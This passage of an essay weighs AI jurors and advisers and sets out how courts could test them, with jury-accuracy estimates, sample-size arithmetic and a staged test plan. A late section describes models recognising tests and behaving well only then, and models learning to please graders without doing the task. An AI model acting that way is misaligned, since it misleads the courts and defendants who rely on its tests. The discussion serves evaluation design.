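Kieffaber, in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2025), defends machine judgment because it would be predictable. He imagines a new republic in 2030 where elected legislators write the laws and a state-sponsored model, Judge.AI, applies them. Citizens can ask Judge.AI whether an action is legal before they do it, and its answer will be the same if they are later prosecuted. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who want judges to stick to the words of a statute, have to welcome this system because predictability is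 their real aim. His argument has some appeal to others too, since it is easier to obey the law when you know how a court will interpret it.

Judge.AI would help much less with a jury's work, which is to decide the facts, because someone has to give it the facts. A man could use it to find out whether he may carry a certain knife, but not whether a witness will one day mistake him for a robber. Kieffaber also asks readers to assume that the system works. He compares law with chess, where computers overtook the best human players, but a wrong verdict is harder to recognize than a lost chess game, because a wrongful conviction can look exactly like a correct one.

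Speed and cost are weaker reasons to replace jurors. Afrouzi agrees that slow and inconsistent courts hurt poor people most, but he blames governments for underfunding the courts and thinks governments could fix much of the problem without AI judges.

One compromise would let defendants choose an AI jury, much as they can sometimes choose a trial by judge. This might satisfy people who object mainly on the defendant's behalf. It would not satisfy Amar, because in his view the jury also belongs to the public, so a defendant could not give it up alone, just as a candidate could not replace an election with an opinion poll. Prosecutors might also offer lighter charges to defendants who gave up a human jury, so the choice would not always be free.

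### Whether people accept a machine's judgment

Experiments in *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (Avery, 2025) suggest that people are less inclined to treat a ruling as law when they know AI helped produce it, and that the effect grows with the court's use of AI. In one experiment, participants considered a court's decision about the permitted uses of a public park. The court either worked alone, used AI for research, or approved an opinion that AI had researched and written. The text of the ruling was identical each time. Participants gave the ruling less moral authority when AI had done the research and writing, and thought it less able to influence people's moral beliefs. The ruling also lost some standing when AI had done only the research. Parallel experiments with legislation had similar results.

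Avery acknowledges that such studies are few and rely on surveys with modest samples. The experiments also concerned judges' rulings and statutes, so they don't show how people would react to an AI jury's verdict, which might come after weeks of news coverage and send someone to prison. Reactions may also differ between countries and tasks. The Japanese participants in Watamura, Liu and Ioku's experiment showed no preference between a judge and an AI that disagreed about a sentence.

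People can react to AI's part in a decision only if they know about it. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75 per cent of the time. A court could therefore protect its authority, at least for a while, by concealing its use of AI. This is a good reason to require disclosure.

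Unlike the other objections, public distrust can be measured and can change with experience. Public trust is also a poor guide to fairness, since many Americans once accepted juries that excluded women and Black citizens.

### Which arguments reach an AI adviser

Role-reversibility applies to whoever passes judgment, so it excludes an AI jury but not an AI adviser without a vote. Its implications for a mixed jury are less clear. If ten people and two AI systems had to agree unanimously, the jury could not convict anyone without the consent of ten people who could stand trial themselves. Amar would instead require only ten of twelve votes to convict. Under that rule, the two AI systems and eight of the people could convict a defendant whom the other two people wanted to acquit.

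Afrouzi's argument also leaves room for some advisers. He points out that the legal demand on a driver comes from the law, and a breathalyzer only supplies a fact that the law mentions. A tool that found every passage in which a witness described the traffic light would be similar. A tool that recommended a conviction would be harder to defend, because jurors might adopt its conclusion without a reason of their own.

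The argument from moral weight applies more directly to AI advisers. Avery cites experimental work in which people tended to defer to AI in morally complex decisions and felt less responsible for the result. Jurors could share the burden with the machine as well as with one another. Chakravarti warns that information from AI can feel like a "salve" in such decisions, although she allows that AI might help jurors see their task more clearly. Distrusting AI would not necessarily protect jurors from its influence. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but were persuaded just as much by language models in everyday moral dilemmas.

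Using an AI adviser is compatible with the democratic argument as long as citizens still decide, but some uses would defeat the purpose of having citizens decide. If Amar's suburban juror asked the adviser how often police officers lie, he might get a more accurate answer than the other juror gave him. But he would have less reason to ask her what happens in her neighborhood, and every jury that used the same adviser would hear the same answer.

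## Setting and testing a pass mark

Anyone who would accept an AI juror or adviser still has to decide how good it must be. A pass mark is a level of performance, set in advance, that a system must reach before a court may use it in a given role. Scholars have proposed several ways to choose one, but most work better for legal questions than for disputed facts.

### Volokh's contest

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Volokh (2019) proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railroad worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. An AI and perhaps ten average human performers do the same tasks, and experts mark the results without knowing which are the AI's. The AI passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It doesn't have to be perfect, because the people it would replace aren't perfect either.

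For legal questions, experts such as retired judges would mark each opinion by whether it persuaded them. Volokh chose persuasion as the standard because lawyers often disagree about the correct answer.

Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, objects that an opinion can be persuasive but wrong. Suppose a park bans vehicles and a court must decide whether a father broke the rule by bringing a baby stroller. A clever opinion against him might make a reader less sure that he followed the rule, while a one-line opinion in his favor leaves the reader's view unchanged. Hasday counts the first opinion as more persuasive, although the reader still thinks it is wrong. But Volokh's test depends on whether the reader agrees with the result in the end, so the one-line opinion does better on it.

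A more serious problem for Volokh is that experts may agree with an opinion because they miss a mistake in it. Fluent writing could make this more likely. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. The examiners found the models' style and language exceptionally good, but no model wrote a judgment that was consistent, logical and based on the right legal provisions. The models are now old. The examiners did notice the errors, which gives some support to Volokh's faith in experts.

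Volokh would test fact-finding by accuracy rather than persuasiveness, because ten retired judges could all be convinced that a neighbor recognized the burglar and still be wrong. In this version of the contest, the AI and the humans would get recordings of live testimony, documents and forensic summaries. Some witnesses would be lying and others honestly mistaken. The organizers would know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later, and would count how often each contestant found it. Volokh would test AI jurors the same way, since jurors give no reasons that experts could mark.

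A fair test would compare an AI jury with a whole human jury rather than with the average juror, because a human jury has twelve members who argue with one another and usually have to agree.

Volokh also suggests promoting an AI the way law firms promote associates. If judges almost never had to revise its draft opinions, and it then won the contest against human judges, it could start deciding cases itself. But few revisions would be weak evidence of accuracy, because the judges may just have stopped checking the drafts. In the Spanish experiment, most people who saw a wrong AI assessment first went on to judge the case wrongly.

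### Tests proposed since

Hasday would have courts assign cases at random to human and AI judges, and would count the judges whose decisions were upheld more often on appeal as more accurate. Top courts choose to hear only a few, unusual cases, so they would also have to review a random sample. Hasday accepts that this method cannot test whether a judge was right to believe a witness, because the appeal judges never saw the witness. The method would suit criminal juries even less. The prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal, so the test would miss every guilty defendant the AI acquitted.

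Hasday describes an earlier proposal by David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho for government agencies that use AI to make decisions. The agency would set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide in the ordinary way and compare the AI's answers with theirs. This could reveal that a system had started to behave strangely, but it uses the human decisions as the standard of correctness.

Baseball's automated umpire is Hasday's best example of a machine that everyone accepts as more accurate than people. Human umpires get about 8 per cent of ball and strike calls wrong, and radar shows which ones, but courts have no equivalent way to tell which jury findings are wrong.

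### The missing answer key

In most real trials nobody can be certain what happened. In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, the statistician Spencer (2006) explains that even with certainty, a verdict can be correct in two senses. It can match what the defendant did, or it can be the verdict the evidence justified. If a man committed a burglary but the prosecution produced little proof, an acquittal is wrong in the first sense and right in the second. An AI that convicted him would reach the truth by ignoring the standard of proof. Each test case therefore needs two answers, one for what the defendant did and one for the verdict the evidence justified.

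If a test uses staged events in which some of the witnesses lie, its organizers know what actually happened. But a volunteer who lies about a mock theft risks nothing, so the lies may not resemble those of a defendant who could go to prison. Experienced lawyers would also have to agree beforehand on which verdict the evidence supports, and the organizers would have to drop cases on which the lawyers disagreed.

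Hasday suggests testing AI on transcripts of real cases in which DNA later settled the question of guilt. These cases have the right stakes, but a model may have read about a famous exoneration during training. Posner and Saran avoided published cases partly for this reason, and changing the names may not disguise a case with unusual facts. Exonerations also involve only innocent people, so the test would need cases in which DNA confirmed guilt too. New mock juries would have to judge all the cases, because the original jury in every exoneration reached the wrong verdict.

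Invented written cases are cheaper, but a model can learn to recognize how their writers describe innocence. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, collected 3,412 real judgments in which South Korean courts acquitted the defendant. An earlier program, trained on artificial innocent cases, classified 83 per cent of these defendants as guilty. Jeong and Lee's method, in which a second copy of a model argues for the defense at each step, classified 17 per cent as guilty. An acquittal does not prove innocence, and the models were small and worked from summaries of the facts. Even so, a court that had tested the earlier program only on artificial cases could have badly underestimated the risk of convicting innocent people.

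### How accurate human juries are

Another substitute for an answer key is the opinion of the judge who heard the same trial. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in more than 3,500 American criminal trials how they would have decided without a jury. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, repeated part of the study with more than 300 trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. Spencer gives these results for the trials that ended in a verdict:

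| | Kalven and Zeisel | Newer trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both would convict | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| Both would acquit | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Only the judge would convict | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Only the jury convicted | 2.3% | 5.5% |

Judges and juries agreed in about 80 per cent of the older trials and 77 per cent of the newer ones. They both convict so often that they would agree 62 per cent of the time by chance.

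Agreement with judges would be a poor pass mark, because an AI that convicted every defendant would have agreed with the judges in 81.7 per cent of the newer trials, more often than the real juries did.

The judges' verdicts are not a neutral standard either. When judges and juries disagree, the jury is usually more lenient, a pattern that *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) calls overwhelming. Kalven and Zeisel thought that closely balanced evidence frees jurors to act on values outside the law. Eisenberg and colleagues' data suggest that judges need less proof to convict than juries do. If judges do need less proof, an AI that applied the standard of proof more strictly than they do would score lower for it.

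Spencer found a way to estimate how accurate juries are without assuming that the judge is right. Suppose judge and jury are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 0.77 gives a p of about 0.87, and a rate of 0.80 gives about 0.89. The equation also has a second solution, in which the judge and jury are both usually wrong, and agreement alone cannot rule it out. Even the first solution probably overstates juries' accuracy, because a convincing liar can fool the judge and jury together, and these shared errors raise the estimate.

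With stronger assumptions, Spencer also estimated each kind of error for the newer trials. Juries convicted about 25 per cent of defendants who were not guilty and acquitted about 14 per cent of those who were guilty. Spencer's figures imply that roughly 72 per cent of the defendants were guilty. Out of 1,000 such defendants, juries would wrongly convict about 70 and wrongly acquit about 100, and one conviction in ten would be a mistake.

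These estimates are rough. The standard error on the 25 per cent is 7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 11 and 39 per cent, and the trials were not a random sample. If the estimate is roughly right, an AI jury could convict one in five innocent defendants and still pass Volokh's contest. A court would have good reason to demand a lower error rate, because a model would repeat its mistakes wherever courts used it. The court should also measure the human error rate again by giving mock juries the same test cases, since those cases may be harder or easier than the trials in four American cities that produced the 25 per cent figure.

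### How many test cases a court needs

Suppose a court will accept an AI jury only if it convicts fewer than 1 per cent of innocent defendants. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of getting through 300 independent cases without a wrongful conviction would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A perfect score on 300 innocent cases shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate on such cases is below 1 per cent, but not that it is zero. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit for any perfect score.

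| Highest acceptable rate of wrongful conviction | Innocent cases needed if the AI makes no mistake | Innocent cases needed if it makes one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | About 60 | About 95 |
| 1% | About 300 | About 475 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,750 |

Small tests can fail good systems as well as pass bad ones. An AI with a true wrongful conviction rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would have only a 22 per cent chance of a perfect score on 300 cases. If the court used 2,000 cases and allowed up to 12 wrongful convictions, the same AI would have about a 79 per cent chance of passing, compared with only about 4 per cent for an AI at the 1 per cent limit.

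This arithmetic assumes independent cases, so running one case 3,000 times does not count as 3,000 cases. Ten versions of each of 300 staged events also count as fewer than 3,000, because a model that misreads one version will often misread the others. If the correlation between versions is 0.2, the formula for counting independent judges gives 3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 1,070 independent cases.

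The test also needs guilty defendants, because the pass mark has to limit both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. In one of Jeong and Lee's experiments, adding the defense lawyer cut wrongful convictions from 53 to 11 per cent but raised wrongful acquittals from 4 to 34 per cent. That change is an improvement if a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, but a court that looked only at wrongful convictions would miss the rise in wrongful acquittals.

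### What an average can hide

An AI can meet the limit overall and still be dangerous for some defendants. In this invented example, it convicts exactly 1 per cent of innocent people:

| Type of case | Innocent defendants | Wrongful convictions | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One eyewitness and no physical evidence | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Everything else | 2,800 | 10 | 0.4% |
| Total | 3,000 | 30 | 1% |

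An average error rate can be low even when the rate is high for one type of case, such as trials that depend on a single eyewitness. The court needs a limit for each important type of case and group of defendants, and about 300 cases with innocent defendants in each to support a limit of 1 per cent. It should name these categories before anyone sees the results, so that a developer cannot choose divisions that hide a high error rate.

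*TriBench-Ko*, the Korean benchmark of true-or-false questions, shows how much a total score can hide. It covers four tasks: summarizing court decisions, finding precedents, identifying legal issues and linking evidence to the claims it is meant to support. It tests each task for four risks: inaccuracy, bias, inconsistency and taking over the judge's role. The scores are a type of average called macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to true and false answers. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5 if true and false were the correct answer equally often.

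GPT-5.4 came first of the 13 models with an overall score of 0.835. It scored 0.933 at rejecting invented facts and laws, but only 0.533 at noticing that a statement had left out something legally important. The models averaged 0.450 at noticing omissions, and 0.293 when the omission was a precedent. The best model at noticing omissions, from the Korean company KT, came fourth overall.

Omissions are also hard for a reader to catch. One model approved a summary that gave the correct finding, that a contract was void because a party had lacked the capacity to make decisions, but left out the evidence for it. A juror who relied on such a summary would see a correct conclusion and have no reason to look for the missing evidence.

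The test may underrate current models. It limited answers to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left almost no room for reasoning, and newer models have replaced GPT-5.4. A court should still use the test's strict consistency rule, under which a model passes a repeated question only if it answers correctly all five times.

Existing benchmarks also leave out much of what happens at a trial. The benchmark in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* excludes full cross-examination and the jurors' discussion. An essay in Advocate Magazine rates AI's legal accuracy as "very good, and improving", but sets aside trials in which witnesses' credibility is disputed, which are the trials that most need a jury.

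### Who should run the tests

Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) summarizes a paper by Neel Guha, Daniel Ho and two colleagues on who tests legal AI. Ho says outsiders know surprisingly little about how well these systems perform or what mistakes they make. Guha attributes this partly to institutional factors: good tests are expensive, the data is often confidential, and developers, law firms, academics and public bodies all have their own incentives.

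The paper's advice depends on how much money is available. With ample funding, a neutral public body could run the tests, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already does for facial recognition. If money is short, testers should concentrate on areas where any information would help most, such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people often ask ordinary chatbots for advice.

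Testing an AI jury would be expensive, since it could take thousands of staged or carefully checked cases. A developer wants to sell its system and a court may want to save money, so neither should mark the test. The testing body can measure how many innocent people a system convicts, but a legislature should set the pass mark in public, because how many such convictions to accept is a political decision.

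The testing body would have to keep its cases secret and publish every attempt, including failures. An AI whose true rate of wrongful conviction is 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score on 300 cases. If its developer submitted ten slightly different versions, each with the same rate and its own fresh set of cases, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 40 per cent.

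### Models that recognize a test

Alignment properties are harder to test than capabilities. A model cannot fake an ability it lacks, but it might ignore an excluded confession only when the case looks like a test. Models can recognize some tests, as they did when Vohra and Ravikiran gave them files that differed only in a name or a hobby.

If a model recognizes a test, its good behavior is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real trial, even though recognizing the test doesn't necessarily improve its behavior. Telling the model that the trial is real won't help much if it still recognizes the test. A better method is to make the test cases look like the court's ordinary work, much as Vohra and Ravikiran disguised their later tests by mixing stronger and weaker files.

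Developers often train models by rewarding answers that a grader scores highly. If the grader's scores don't match what users or developers want, a model could learn to get high scores instead of doing the task well.

This is a reason not to train an AI juror on the kind of test it has to pass. If a panel of retired judges rewarded cautious-sounding opinions, the model could learn to sound cautious without becoming more careful about convicting. Volokh's persuasion test is especially vulnerable to this because its whole aim is to please the panel. A tester could look for the problem by giving the model the same case twice, with a note that the examiner favors convictions in one version and acquittals in the other, and checking that the verdict stays the same.

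### A staged test plan

A court could combine these methods in stages, starting with the role where mistakes do the least harm. All numbers in this plan are illustrative.

| Role | What to measure | What stops use | What forces a retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated juror | Forecasts for 50 cases, recorded before human mock juries decide them | It does no better than always guessing the usual verdict, or its jurors disagree less than half as much as people do | A new model version or a new type of case |
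| AI adviser | Mock jurors' verdicts with and without the adviser, including cases in which its advice is deliberately wrong | Wrongful convictions rise by 5 percentage points, or it leaves out important evidence in more than 1 per cent of cases | A new model version, new instructions or a change in when jurors see the advice |
| AI juror alongside humans | Both kinds of error, bias, obedience to the judge, and how often human jurors follow its mistakes | It votes to convict more than 1 per cent of innocent defendants in any group, or acquits more of the guilty than human jurors do | Any change to the model, its settings or its hidden instructions |
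| AI jury | The whole panel's errors on at least 3,000 new innocent cases and as many guilty ones, then a year of shadow trials | The results do not support a limit of 0.1 per cent overall and 1 per cent in each group, or it acquits more of the guilty than human juries do | Any change to any member of the panel, or to the law it applies |

Passing one stage should not count towards the next. A good simulated juror copies human mistakes, which is a fault in an AI juror. An adviser that is accurate on its own could still make jurors worse by discouraging them from thinking, so the adviser stage has to measure the jurors' verdicts. If 10 per cent of mock jurors would convict an innocent defendant without advice, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 15 per cent would require nearly 700 verdicts with the adviser and nearly 700 without it.

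In a shadow trial, the AI jury receives the record of a real trial and returns a sealed verdict that has no effect on the case. Shadow trials cannot measure accuracy, because nobody knows the right answer. They can reveal practical failures, such as a model that loses track of a three-week transcript, and conviction rates that differ sharply from those in the tests. The testing body could also mix in cases with known answers, presented in the same format, to check whether the AI does as well as it did in the tests when nothing marks these cases as a test.

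Once the AI jury is in use, every court should suspend it after one confirmed wrongful conviction until investigators find the cause. Courts don't suspend all human juries after a wrongful conviction, but the AI jury needs a stricter rule because, unlike human juries, it wouldn't have different members in the next trial.

A retest should compare verdicts case by case, because the new version may have new faults that don't change the total. Two versions of a model could each convict 3 of the same 3,000 innocent defendants, with no defendant convicted by both. Each retest must include some new cases, because old ones may leak into training data. The court should keep using the old version until the new one passes, and it should finish every trial with the version it started with.
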